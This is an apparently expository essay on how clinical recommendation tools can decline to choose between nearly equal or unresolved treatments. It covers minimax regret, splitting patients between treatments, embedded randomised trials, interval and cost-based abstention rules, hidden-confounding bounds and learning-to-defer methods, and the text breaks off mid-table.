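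The recommendations steered clinicians, but fairly weakly. Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, and those who knew it best only 5%. Jacobs and colleagues recruited them through social media and tested them on hypothetical patients, and busy clinicians treating real patients might rely on a tool more or less than they did. The incorrect drugs were also plainly poor choices, such as venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, rather than drugs almost as good as the best option. No screen told clinicians that the leading drugs were too close to rank, so the experiment compares recommending a drug with showing no recommendation, rather than with explicitly declining to choose.

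If two treatments were exactly equal for every patient, no one would lose anything by being steered towards one. The experiment matters for abstention because a recommendation that can pull a psychiatrist towards a poor drug can presumably also override a patient's mild preference or a detail the clinician only half remembers. Such preferences and details ought to decide the choice when treatments are nearly equal.

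### Everyone on the same drug

When the evidence cannot rank two treatments, a clinician who picks the worse one harms some patients, but other clinicians may pick the better one. If a tool that thousands of clinicians follow picks the worse one, the same mistake is repeated everywhere. Manski (2009) illustrates this in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* with an imaginary disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. Researchers know that one of two treatments works, but not which one, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, the whole population either lives or dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, exactly half survive.

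If each treatment is equally likely to be the one that works, the expected number of survivors is the same whether everyone gets one treatment or the population is split between the two. Splitting only rules out both losing everyone and saving everyone, and Manski accepts that one can reasonably argue for either plan. So correlated errors are a reason not to give everyone the same treatment only if one thinks a single very large loss is worse than many scattered losses of the same total size.

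He adds that if infection comes in two waves, splitting the first wave between the treatments shows how to treat the second. In x-pox, giving everyone the same treatment would show this too, because the patients would either all survive or all die. With ordinary diseases, some patients recover on either treatment, so a hospital that gives everyone A can't tell from their outcomes how they would have done on B. It could compare them with earlier patients who took B, but that comparison becomes less reliable as the rest of their care changes. When clinicians disagree, their records contain recent patients on both treatments, although hidden confounding may bias the comparison.

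Loss of data matters even when two treatments are nearly equivalent for any one patient. Rogers, Flynn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Diuretics in Normal Care (EVIDENCE)* that small differences between commonly prescribed drugs could have significant effects on public health. A patient might sensibly ignore a difference of 1 percentage point, which is below the 3-point threshold used earlier, but among a million patients it comes to 10,000 people. If every tool picks the same drug because the two look equal, nobody may ever discover such a difference.

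### Why not wait for a significant result?

One way to avoid premature ranking is to keep standard care unless a new treatment does significantly better. Manski has argued for about twenty years that this is a poor rule. The usual test allows a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, but a 10–20% chance of missing one that is better, and the theory gives no reason why patients should prefer the second mistake. The test also ignores how much patients lose by each mistake, and it was designed to compare two treatments, but clinicians often have several to choose from.

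Manski illustrates the problem with an early Covid-19 trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir. Of 99 patients assigned to the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, against 25 of 100 on standard care alone. The difference was 5.8 percentage points in the drugs' favour, with a confidence interval from 17.3 points better to 5.7 points worse. The investigators concluded that they had observed no benefit. Manski thinks a clinician could reasonably have read the result as suggestive evidence for the drugs, especially since standard care for the new disease was changing quickly and had no record of success to defer to. The much larger RECOVERY trial, which found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, had not yet reported.

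Manski measures the quality of a rule by its regret, which for two treatments is the chance of choosing the worse one multiplied by how much worse it is. Suppose that a trial's estimate has a normal distribution with standard error s, and that the new treatment is truly better by Δ. A clinician might always choose the treatment with the better average result, which Manski calls the empirical success rule, or might switch only after a significant result. The regrets are

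empirical success: Δ × Φ(−Δ/s)

significance test: Δ × Φ(1.96 − Δ/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first is never more than about 0.17s, whichever treatment is better. The second reaches about 1.03s, six times as much. In the Covid-19 trial s was about 5.9 points, so the worst average loss was about 1 death per 100 patients for a clinician who followed the better result and about 6 per 100 for one who waited for significance.

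Trials can also be smaller if their size is chosen to limit regret. The MSLT-II investigators enrolled 1,939 patients and accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference, which is a regret of 0.17 × 5 = 0.85 points. Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would be enough to keep regret to that level.

Choosing a treatment is different from claiming that it is better, and ignoring the difference leads tools to rank treatments prematurely. On Manski's argument, a clinician who must treat a patient today does best to choose the treatment with the higher estimate, however shaky, provided that the estimate covers side effects, cost and whatever else the patient cares about. That estimate is still probably too high, and the comparison is still unresolved. A tool can show the clinician the higher estimate, labelled as only a tie-break.

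### Minimax regret, worked through

Larger studies reduce chance error, but some uncertainty remains no matter how many patients take part. If a fifth of the patients drop out and nobody learns what happened to them, a bigger study with the same dropout rate will still be missing a fifth of the outcomes. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data and the assumptions people find credible can narrow the answer only to a range.

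Suppose treatment A helps between 50% and 70% of patients, treatment B helps between 40% and 75%, and any combination within those ranges is possible. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends minimax regret for choices like this. The planner works out the largest regret each choice could bring and picks the choice with the smallest.

- Choosing A turns out worst if A helps 0.50 and B would have helped 0.75. The regret is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.
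- Choosing B turns out worst if B helps 0.40 and A would have helped 0.70. The regret is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30.

The planner therefore chooses A. In general, write L for the lower end of a treatment's range and U for the upper end. The largest regret from choosing A is U_B − L_A, and from choosing B it is U_A − L_B. The planner should choose B when

U_B − L_A > U_A − L_B,

which rearranges to L_B + U_B > L_A + U_A. So B is the choice when the middle of its range is higher than the middle of A's. Here the midpoints are 0.575 for B and 0.60 for A.

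An older criterion, maximin, picks the treatment with the better worst case, which here is also A. The two criteria would disagree if B's range were 0.45 to 0.80. Minimax regret would then favour B, but maximin would still favour A because A's worst case is 0.50 and B's is 0.45.

Minimax regret depends heavily on the ends of the ranges. If B's upper limit were 0.85 instead of 0.75, the largest regret from choosing A would rise to 0.35 and the planner would switch to B, even if everyone thought 0.85 very unlikely. A planner who assigns probabilities to the possible values can avoid this by choosing the treatment with the higher expected outcome, but then has to defend those probabilities. Manski claims only that minimax regret gives a reasonable choice, since no criterion can identify the best treatment when the data are insufficient to do so.

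### Splitting the patients

A health service can also give some patients A and others B. If it gives B to a share δ, its largest average loss is 0.25 × (1 − δ) if B is better and 0.30 × δ if A is better. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal:

0.25 × (1 − δ) = 0.30 × δ, so δ = 0.25 / 0.55 ≈ 0.45.

About 45% of patients receive B, and the largest average loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.14. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the general formula for B's share: (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]. When the service has to treat everyone alike, *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) shows that it should choose B if this share is at least one half, which is the same as the midpoint condition.

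Splitting patients between the treatments protects only the group as a whole. A patient who receives B may still lose 0.30, and a clinician with one patient has no group to split.

Whether splitting helps also depends on where the uncertainty comes from. According to *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021), minimax regret leads to a single treatment when chance error is large compared with the range of possible effects that would remain after unlimited data, and to randomising when chance error is small compared with that range. When randomising, the planner in effect adds random noise to the estimate and then picks whichever treatment comes out ahead. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that, in a large class of these problems, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest possible maximum regret. All of them randomise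 for at least some data, and the paper proposes one that randomises as little as possible. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) finds that a planner who gives large regrets extra weight, for instance by squaring them, should split patients even when chance error is the only source of uncertainty.

### Pick, defer or randomise

When the evidence cannot rank two treatments, a tool can therefore name the minimax-regret choice, defer to someone else, or offer the patient a place in a trial that assigns the treatment at random. The comparison below applies these options to the worked example, assuming that clinicians who receive the deferred choice don't know which treatment is better and split evenly between the two.

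| Course | Largest average loss | Evidence for later patients |
|---|---|---|
| The tool picks A for everyone | 0.25 | almost none about B |
| The tool defers and clinicians divide evenly | 0.15 | records of both treatments, open to hidden confounding |
| A trial gives B to 45% of patients | 0.14 | a fair comparison |

Deferring to clinicians works surprisingly well here because clinicians who disagree spread the risk almost as evenly as a planner would. If they choose better than chance, the loss falls below 0.15. If they all habitually choose the same treatment, or the tool defers to a default procedure that always gives A, the loss is 0.25 again.

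Picking is best when treatment can't wait, the estimates cover the outcomes this patient cares about, nobody available knows anything relevant that the model lacks, and no suitable trial is open. Deferring is best when the patient's values or the clinician's knowledge could settle the choice and somebody has time to consider them. A treatment rule can account for that time with a penalty for abstaining. Randomising is best when both treatments are in accepted use, the patient has no strong reason to prefer either, enough similar patients will need treatment later, and the health service records their outcomes and will act on them.

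The Diuretic Comparison Project was one such trial. It randomly assigned 13,523 older patients already taking hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure at 72 US Veterans Affairs medical centres to stay on it or switch to chlorthalidone, a similar drug, according to *Developing and evaluating per-protocol adherence definitions in a large pragmatic clinical trial*. The patients' own clinicians managed the prescriptions and could change them. *Chlorthalidone vs Hydrochlorothiazide and Kidney Outcomes in Patients With Hypertension* reports that recruitment ran through the electronic health record. Clinicians consented electronically, software searched their patient lists for people who qualified, and staff obtained each patient's consent by telephone. The trial found no significant difference in cardiovascular events between the drugs.

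*Provider experiences with and attitudes about an embedded pragmatic clinical trial* surveyed 180 of the clinicians. 67% thought the time the trial took was reasonable, and only two thought it had harmed their relationship with patients. All 180 had agreed to take part, so the survey probably missed clinicians who disliked the idea.

Software can now do the randomising as well. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* reports that a system built at the University of California, San Francisco, and later installed at UCLA can assign patients when a clinician places an order. UCLA used it to test an alert against needlessly repeating a blood-sugar test, and found that the alert worked. Connecting the system to a tool that declines to choose between two drugs looks technically feasible, but a drug trial needs stricter consent and safety monitoring than a trial of an alert, and longer follow-up,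 often lasting years.

Manski proposes adaptive diversification, in which the planner recalculates each treatment's share for every new group of patients. If early results narrowed A's range to 0.55–0.60 and B's to 0.58–0.66, the formula would give B to about 85% of the next group. Each group gets the allocation that looks best for it at the time, so no one receives a worse allocation for the sake of later patients.

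### Objections to randomising patients

Manski has found that people who accept diversification in finance often object to it in medicine, because it gives different treatments to patients who are alike. He replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, and that the public accepts random tax audits and has accepted draft lotteries. But public tolerance for chance in sharing out burdens doesn't show that a patient should accept it from a doctor, whose duty is to that patient.

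A harder objection is that the evidence may lean one way. In the worked example, A looks slightly better, yet 45% of patients get B. *Evidence-based uncertainty*, a 2026 article, maintains that randomising is defensible only under equipoise. But *Rejoinder*, a 2026 reply to a critic of adaptive trials, argues that equipoise has never required an even division of opinion. If 40% of experts favour a treatment and may ethically give it to all their patients, it can't be unethical to give patients some chance of receiving it. On that reading, a slight lean towards A doesn't rule out randomising. The argument holds only if some informed experts would prescribe B, and wide statistical ranges alone don't guarantee that any would.

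An individual clinician may prefer one treatment even when the profession as a whole is divided. *A qualitative study to understand the challenges of conducting randomised controlled trials*, on trials in advanced bowel cancer, found that some clinicians would not enrol patients because they preferred one of the treatments, and that surgeons often preferred surgery. If a doctor has a good reason for that preference, the patient should not be in the trial. A preference based only on habit is harder to deal with, and it can look the same to an outsider as one based on a good reason.

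Consent is the most contested point. *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent*, a report of a workshop on emergency care at the US National Institutes of Health, argues that the present arrangement is itself unethical, because arbitrary differences between clinicians expose patients to inferior treatments and nobody learns from the differences. It cites preventable cardiac arrests that went unnoticed in routine care until the PREOXI trial. Most attendees thought that at least some trials of existing treatments could go ahead without individual consent. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* similarly argues that such trials replace arbitrary selection with random selection.

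Both arguments are strongest where the choice of treatment really is arbitrary. It may be in an emergency, when the patient often can't discuss it. In a clinic, some choices that look arbitrary in the records reflect the patient's wishes, which random assignment without consent would override. The Diuretic Comparison Project enrolled more than 13,000 people and still telephoned each of them for consent first. A tool that alternated its recommendations between two drugs without telling patients would spread the risk just as well, but it would make them subjects of an experiment they had never agreed to join.

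## How is a rule for declining to choose between two treatments written?

A treatment rule that can abstain must specify which results lead to treatment A, treatment B or no recommendation. Some rules check whether the interval for the difference between treatments excludes zero, or lies beyond some larger margin. Others compare the expected gain from naming a treatment with the value of abstaining. A third kind, meant for records of ordinary care, calculates how far hidden confounding could have shifted the estimated difference.

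In the formulas below, L and U are the lower and upper ends of the interval for the difference (A minus B), and m is the smallest worthwhile difference.

### Interval rules

The simplest rule names a treatment only if the interval excludes zero:

name A if L > 0, name B if U < 0, otherwise abstain.

This is a significance test that abstains when the result isn't significant. It names A even for the near-equivalent result of 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) in the earlier table. A stricter rule requires the interval to clear the smallest worthwhile difference:

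name A if L > m, name B if U < −m, otherwise abstain.

With m = 3, the stricter rule names A only for the result of 6 (4 to 8). It abstains for 5 (1 to 9), because A's advantage might be as small as 1 point.

The stricter rule needs a lot of data. Suppose A is truly 6 points better, twice the smallest worthwhile difference of 3, and a study estimates this with a standard error of about 2 points, as in the 5 (1 to 9) result. The whole interval lies above 3 only if the estimate exceeds 7, which happens in about 31% of such studies. In the other 69%, the rule leads to abstention even though a worthwhile difference exists. A rule that only requires the interval to exclude zero would select A in about 84% of these studies.

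The margin can differ between the two directions. If A is a daily tablet and B a weekly infusion, a patient might want A unless B is at least 5 points better. The rule then names A if L > −5, so it names A for the near-equivalent result of 0.5 (−1 to 2). It still abstains for the result of 2 (−6 to 10), because B might be 6 points better.

With a single margin m, a tool abstains both when the treatments are nearly equivalent and when the comparison is unresolved. It can distinguish these cases by also checking whether the interval stays between −m and m or extends past both.

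Interval rules don't account for what happens after the tool abstains. If clinicians then choose between the treatments as if by coin toss, the rule that requires the interval to exclude zero has a largest average regret of about 0.51s, where s is the standard error. A clinician who always picks the treatment with the higher estimate has a third of that, 0.17s. By this measure, abstaining whenever a result isn't significant makes sense only if deferral leads to something better than a coin toss.

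### Cost rules

Cost rules put a value on abstaining. They go back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on programs that classify patterns, such as printed letters. As Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, summarise it, Chow's rule abstains whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds the cost of abstaining. If a mistake costs 1, abstaining costs c, and P is the probability of the likeliest answer, the rule is

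abstain if 1 − P > c.

At c = 0.2, a program answers if its most likely answer has a probability of 90% and abstains if the probability is 70%. With only two possible answers, that probability is always at least 50%, so the program never abstains if c is 0.5 or more.

Chow's rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is more appropriate for recognizing letters than for choosing treatments. For the estimate of 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5), the chance that A is better is 99.8%, so the rule would choose A even though its advantage is too small to matter. A rule for treatments should instead weigh each mistake by how much worse it makes the patient's outcome. It also has to be learned without knowing the right answers, since nobody observes which treatment would have been better for a particular patient.

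Sawarni and colleagues therefore give abstention a reward in the same units as the outcome. If Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes a patient would have on the two treatments, a rule that abstains receives

(Y(1) + Y(0)) / 2 + p.

The first part is the average result of choosing a treatment by coin toss. The second part, p, is a fixed bonus for any advantage abstaining has over the coin toss.

Suppose A helps 53 patients in 100 and B helps 50. A coin toss would help 51.5 on average, so naming A gains 1.5 points, which is half the difference. If p is 1 point, abstaining is worth 52.5 and the rule should name A. If p is 2 points, abstaining is worth 53.5 and the rule should abstain. In general, if τ is the conditional average treatment effect, naming the better treatment beats a coin toss by |τ|/2 and abstaining beats it by p. Abstaining therefore pays when

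|τ| / 2 < p, which is the same as |τ| < 2p.

In an informal explanation, Sawarni and colleagues use the condition |τ| < p, which is correct but stricter than necessary. In a later algorithm, they set p to h/2, which matches the break-even point, for patients whose effects are all at least h in size.

The next table applies both interval rules and two versions of the cost rule to the five earlier results. The cost rule here treats each estimate as the true value, so it names A whenever the estimate exceeds 2p.

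| Estimated difference, A minus B (95% interval) | Interval must exclude 0 | Interval must clear 3 | Cost rule, p = 0.5 | Cost rule, p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (−1 to 2) | abstain | abstain | abstain | abstain |
| 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) | A | abstain | A | abstain |
| 2 (−6 to 10) | abstain | abstain | A | abstain |
| 5 (1 to 9) | A | abstain | A | A |
| 6 (4 to 8) | A | A | A | A |

With p = 1.5, the break-even point equals the smallest worthwhile difference, and the rule selects A for the two results whose estimates exceed it. With p = 0.5, the rule also selects A for the unresolved result of 2 (−6 to 10). Selecting A there follows Manski's argument that an uncertain estimate can still be the best guide when somebody has to choose.

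Shrinkage makes the cost rule more cautious about imprecise estimates. Suppose experience with similar drugs suggests that true differences are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. Shrinkage then reduces the estimate of 2 (−6 to 10) to about 0.7, and the rule with p = 0.5 abstains. The more precise estimate of 1.5 falls only to 1.46, so the rule still names A.

Designers assume a value for p because ordinary patient records don't show what would have happened if a tool had abstained. To measure p, researchers would have to compare patients whose clinicians saw a named treatment with similar patients whose clinicians saw an abstention. If abstaining takes up time that the clinic needs for other patients, the true value of p could be negative, and then the tool should always name a treatment.

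A fixed bonus for abstaining works well for a patient's dislike of needles, which is unrelated to how much the treatments differ on the measured outcome, but less well for a clinician's extra knowledge. As shown earlier, that knowledge is worth more when the treatments differ more. The tool's own accuracy is too, so the choice between naming a treatment and deferring to the clinician depends only on whether the tool or the clinician is more likely to pick the better treatment, whatever the size of the effect.

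### Learning where to abstain

In practice nobody knows τ for each kind of patient, and Sawarni and colleagues avoid estimating it. They start from a set of candidate treatment rules, such as all decision trees with up to three levels of yes-or-no questions, and abstain where good candidates disagree. With data from a randomised trial, the method has five steps:

1. Split the patients into two halves.
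2. In the first half, estimate the average outcome under every candidate rule and find the rule with the highest estimate. Each estimate uses the patients whose actual treatment matches the rule's choice, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive that treatment.
3. Keep every candidate whose estimate is close enough to the highest that chance could explain the gap.
4. Turn each of these candidates into an abstaining rule, which names a treatment where the candidate agrees with the top rule and abstains where it doesn't.
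5. In the second half, estimate the value of each abstaining rule, including p for every abstention, and return the one with the highest value.

The allowance in step 3 shrinks as the number of patients grows. It is larger for candidates that differ from the top rule on more patients, because those comparisons are noisier.

Suppose the top rule gives A to everyone over 60 and B to everyone else, and a near-optimal candidate uses a cutoff of 70 instead. The abstaining version names A above 70 and B below 60, and abstains in between. If a fifth of the patients are in their sixties and A is 2 points better for them in the second half of the data, naming A gains 1 point over a coin toss for each of them. With p = 1.5, abstaining gains 1.5 points, which is half a point more. Averaged across all patients, the difference is 0.1 points, so the abstaining version scores higher in step 5.

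This approach treats disagreement like that between Bouvier and colleagues' 22 methods as a reason to abstain, but it can detect only disagreements among its own candidates. If every candidate leaves out kidney function, they will not disagree about patients whose kidney function makes the choice uncertain.

Sawarni and colleagues measure regret against the best candidate rule that always names a treatment. With n patients they prove that, with high probability, this regret is no more than a constant times

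(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p n κ²).

Here d measures how flexible the set of candidates is, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. κ is a lower limit on any patient's probability of receiving either treatment, and equals ½ in an evenly randomised trial. If abstentions earn no bonus and a coin toss settles them, the limit becomes a constant times

(1/κ) × √[(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n].

Apart from the logarithm, ten times as many patients reduce the first limit to a tenth but the second only to about a third.

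The improvement is faster only if the bonus p is large enough. If we ignore everything except p and n, the first limit is 1/(pn) and the second is 1/√n, so the first is lower only when p exceeds 1/√n. That means a bonus of more than 1 percentage point with 10,000 patients, and more than about 3 with 1,000. The constants and other terms would shift these figures, but a small bonus clearly brings little advantage in a small study.

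Some of the apparent improvement also comes from the bonus. The first limit credits the abstaining rule with p each time it abstains but gives the comparison rule no bonus. Patients benefit by that amount only if deferring is worth p.

Designers who don't trust any single value of p can try several. Sawarni and colleagues learn one abstaining rule for each of several bonuses and replace every abstention with the choice current practice would make. They then test each combined rule on separate data, without any bonus, and return the first that beats current practice. Because they test several rules, each test has to be stricter. With five bonuses and an overall error rate of 5%, each test is allowed an error rate of 1%.

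In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, all on synthetic data, the method wrongly passed a rule no more than 5% of the time. With 500 patients or fewer, it did worse than testing only the rule with the highest estimate. With 1,000 patients or more, it found improvements more often than that simpler approach, and the improvements were larger.

The bonus can also represent the risk that outcomes have changed since researchers collected the data. Suppose the average outcomes on the two treatments may have fallen by up to α in total. If the whole fall happened to one treatment, naming that treatment exposes patients to all of it, while a coin toss exposes them to only half. Sawarni and colleagues show that a planner guarding against the worst case should act as if p = α/2. If a hospital thinks its outcomes could be 4 points worse than the trial's, p is 2 points and the rule abstains when the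 effect is below 4 points.

### Rules for hidden confounding

Sawarni and colleagues extend their method to records of ordinary care, but still assume no hidden confounding. If an unrecorded factor, such as fitness, does confound the comparison, any of the rules so far may lead to a confident choice of the wrong treatment. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, therefore separate statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the number of patients grows, from causal uncertainty, which doesn't. They suggest setting a limit for each and deferring when the resulting range of effects includes both benefit and harm.

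Most of these rules describe the strength of hidden confounding with a number called Λ (lambda), from the marginal sensitivity model. Let e(x) be the probability that a patient with recorded characteristics x received A, and e(x, u) the same probability once the hidden characteristic u is known too. The model assumes that

1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Λ is 2 and half of similar patients received A, knowing a patient's fitness could move that patient's chance of having received A to anywhere from one third to two thirds.

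Suppose half the patients received each treatment, and 56% of those on A and 50% of those on B recovered. At Λ = 2, each patient on A could represent as few as 0.5 ÷ ⅔ = 0.75 patients in the whole group, or as many as 0.5 ÷ ⅓ = 1.5. A looks worst if every recovery counts for only 0.75, which lowers its recovery rate to 0.56 × 0.75 = 42%. It looks best if every failure counts for only 0.75, so that 33% fail and 67% recover. The same calculation for B gives 37.5% to 62.5%. A's advantage could therefore range from 42 − 62.5 = −20.5 points to 67 − 37.5 = 29.5 points, so the rule abstains.

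In this example the range reaches zero at a Λ of about 1.14, far below 2. At that value, the hidden characteristic changes a patient's chance of receiving A from 50% to no more than 53%. Very mild confounding can therefore account for all of a 6-point difference in hospital records, even before allowing for chance.

In *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021), Jesson and colleagues proposed deferring whenever the range includes zero. They tested the rule on IHDP, an infant health dataset with simulated outcomes, after hiding one characteristic from the model. The more patients the rule deferred, the fewer of its remaining recommendations were wrong. It worked best when the range allowed for a shortage of similar patients as well as for confounding. *B-Learner* (2023) repeats the experiment with a newer method for calculating the range.

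Researchers can't determine Λ from the data. *When to Act and When to Ask* (Ghoummaid and Shalit, 2024) says that they usually set it by comparing with characteristics they did record. For instance, if leaving out age would change patients' odds of treatment by a factor of 1.3, they might assume that an unrecorded characteristic could do as much. The paper adds that designers can instead adjust Λ until the tool defers the number of patients they want. This suits a clinic that can review only 20% of cases, but Λ then depends on the clinic's staffing and is no longer an estimate of how strong the confounding might be.

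### Learning when the clinician does better

A rule that defers whenever the tool is uncertain doesn't account for whether the clinician will do any better. Researchers who study "learning to defer" try to predict this too. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) states the standard goal, which is to send each case to whoever has the lowest total of expected error and consultation fee.

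Suppose a tool defers to a clinician whenever its chance of error exceeds 20%, and each consultation carries a penalty equal to 5 percentage points of error. In one case, the tool has a 30% chance of being wrong and the clinician 40%, so the tool defers even though the clinician is more likely to be wrong. In another case, the tool has a 10% chance of being wrong and the clinician 2%. The tool decides that case itself, although the clinician's total, including the penalty, is 7 points and the tool's is 10. Learning to defer would reverse both decisions because it compares these totals.

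For treatments, error rates like these are hard to obtain because nobody knows which choices were wrong. Ghoummaid and Shalit instead use penalties calculated from the range of possible outcomes under hidden confounding. The penalty for naming A is the highest plausible outcome on B minus the lowest plausible outcome on A, which equals the largest regret in Manski's minimax-regret calculation. The penalty for deferring is the lowest plausible outcome on the treatment the clinician didn't choose minus the outcome the patient had. A model then learns from all the patients whether naming A, naming B or deferring has the lowest penalty for each kind of patient.

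At Λ = 1.2, the earlier example gives ranges of about 51.6% to 59.7% for A and 45.8% to 54.2% for B. The loss from naming A is 54.2 − 51.6 = 2.6 points, and the loss from naming B is about 14. The loss from deferral is 45.8 − 56 = −10.2 for patients who received A and 51.6 − 50 = 1.6 for those who received B, an average of −4.3. The model therefore defers. Ghoummaid and Shalit also offer an "optimistic" version, which uses the highest plausible outcome on the other treatment rather than the lowest. This raises the average loss from deferral to 3.9, so the model names A. The designers' choice of version can therefore change the recommendation.

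In *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, Gao and Yin (2025) instead look for the rule that does best in the worst case Λ allows. Their method can also learn individual clinicians' strengths and send patients to them accordingly. Ghoummaid and Shalit point out that the method gives weight mainly to patients whose actual treatment matched the proposed rule, and that it doesn't model outcomes. They argue that it may therefore perform poorly, especially when designers set Λ wrongly.

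To compare the methods, Ghoummaid and Shalit simulated patients whose outcomes on both treatments they knew. The hidden characteristic was which of the two outcomes would be lower, and it changed the simulated clinician's odds of giving the treatment by a factor of about 12. Their rule outperformed the simulated clinicians, rules that never deferred, and Gao and Yin's method. It also did well on the infant-health data. But real clinicians rarely have private information as useful as knowing which treatment will work, so the simulation probably makes deferral look better than it would be in a clinic.

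Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* that Ghoummaid and Shalit's deferral cost depends on each patient's outcome, which is partly due to chance. In their example, the plausible outcomes are 5 to 15 on one treatment and 8 to 18 on the other, and the clinician chose the second. If the patient's outcome is 17, the deferral cost is 5 − 17 = −12, and if it is 9, the deferral cost is 5 − 9 = −4. Averaging over many similar patients removes much of this noise, but the data may include few of them.

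Li and colleagues' own method uses only the ranges. Its score for deferral is the length of the overlap divided by the total length covered. Here the ranges overlap from 8 to 15 and together cover 5 to 18, so the score is 7/13, or about 0.54. The two treatments score 0.39 and 0.61, based on the midpoints of their ranges, and the rule is to select the option with the highest of the three scores. It would therefore select the second treatment, although that treatment could be anywhere from 7 points worse to 13 points better than the first. Because the two treatment scores always add up to 1, the method can defer only when the overlap is more than half the total length. It also does not account for how well clinicians have done, which was the original reason for learning to defer.

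In simulations adapted from Gao and Yin's, Li and colleagues' method outperformed both earlier methods at nearly every assumed strength of confounding. Ghoummaid and Shalit had earlier found that their method outperformed Gao and Yin's. Each team tested its own method against its rivals' on simulated outcomes, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Both teams also assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case will do what past clinicians did. But a clinician who knows the tool has declined to choose might act differently, by thinking longer or following a habit.

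A diagnostic study suggests that learned deferral can be fragile. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five uncertainty thresholds for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease, in a collection of 101,442 photographs. At first, the learned methods correctly deferred photographs that they would have misclassified, but one method's performance got worse once it deferred more than about 15% of photographs, and the other's once it deferred more than about 40%. Slight changes to the cost setting greatly changed how many photographs they deferred. One method mostly deferred photographs that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Both performed poorly when the researchers added blur or noise.

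Most of the thresholds did better, but they also had problems. With one threshold, accuracy on the remaining photographs fell as it deferred more, and with others a tiny change in the threshold could defer every photograph. Wundram and Baumgartner trained the learned methods with a fixed penalty for deferral and no information about how well doctors read each photograph. Their results therefore suggest caution about learned deferral in general, but they don't show whether learning a clinician's strengths is worthwhile.

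### Who should set the margin, and when

People have to set the margin m, the bonus p and the confounding strength Λ, and different people are qualified to set each one. Patients and their clinicians should set m, because it depends on how much benefit would make up for a treatment's burdens. The clinic that receives the deferred cases knows best what p should be. Λ should be set by someone who knows how doctors chose between the treatments when the records were made, and what they didn't write down.

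A developer shouldn't set these numbers alone. A tool that often abstains may be harder to sell, so its developer has a reason to prefer a small margin, a small bonus and a Λ close to 1. A drug's manufacturer may also prefer a margin that its own product clears.

Gutman and colleagues advise developers and clinicians to define a recommendation system together, ideally before anyone collects or analyses patient data. They should agree on which decision it will cover, when clinicians make that decision, and which patients it applies to. The margin should be set in the same discussion, because any interval that excludes zero will clear a small enough positive margin. A result of 5 (1 to 9), for example, fails at a margin of 3 but passes at 0.9. If designers can lower the margin until the rule selects a treatment, the strict interval rule only requires the interval to exclude zero.

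They could do the same with the other numbers. In the hospital-records example, the bound rule selects A at Λ = 1.1 and abstains at 1.2, and the data cannot prove which value is right. Someone who has already seen A come out ahead may find 1.1 more reasonable without meaning to cheat.

A fixed margin doesn't have to be the same for every patient. A tool could ask each patient how much better the infusion would have to be for them to give up the tablet. It can ask this years after the study, as long as it does so before showing the patient any results.

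Agreeing on the margin early also lets designers calculate how often the rule will abstain. Reducing the 69% in the earlier example to 20% would require a standard error of about 1.07 points instead of 2, and therefore about 3.6 times as many patients. If they can't recruit that many, they can accept frequent abstention or switch to a cost rule before they know which treatment it would favour.

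## What can a system return when there are more than two options?

With more than two treatments, a system can often use the data to rule some out even if it can't identify the best one. Suppose four treatments help 60, 59, 45 and 40 patients in 100, and the system can't separate the top two. If it defers the whole choice to a clinician who picks at random, 51 patients in 100 will benefit on average. If it first removes the two worse options, a random choice between the other two will help 59.5 on average. Real clinicians choose better than at random, but deferring the whole choice still withholds information they could use.

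A set-valued rule can return several acceptable treatments. For a patient with characteristics x, it returns a set C(x). Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues describe ordinary deferral as a special case in which C(x) contains either one treatment or all of them. With four treatments, ordinary deferral has 5 possible outputs and a set-valued rule has 15. The main methods differ in their criteria for keeping a treatment in the set.

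### Treatments that do better on different outcomes

One reason to return several treatments is that each does better on a different outcome. Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2018) proposed a rule for this case in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, first circulated in 2012. The rule uses two outcomes, Y and Z, and a threshold for the smallest worthwhile difference in each, Δ_Y and Δ_Z. Clinicians can set the thresholds separately, so nobody has to decide, for example, how much weight gain a given relief of symptoms is worth.

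For two treatments, the rule names one if it is better by a worthwhile amount on at least one outcome and not worse by a worthwhile amount on the other. Otherwise it returns both. A tool can apply the same test to every pair in a longer list and drop any treatment that loses a comparison. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 3 for each outcome:

| Treatment | Patients helped, per 100 | Patients without serious side effects, per 100 |
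|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 |
| B | 59 | 81 |
| C | 52 | 92 |
| D | 50 | 82 |

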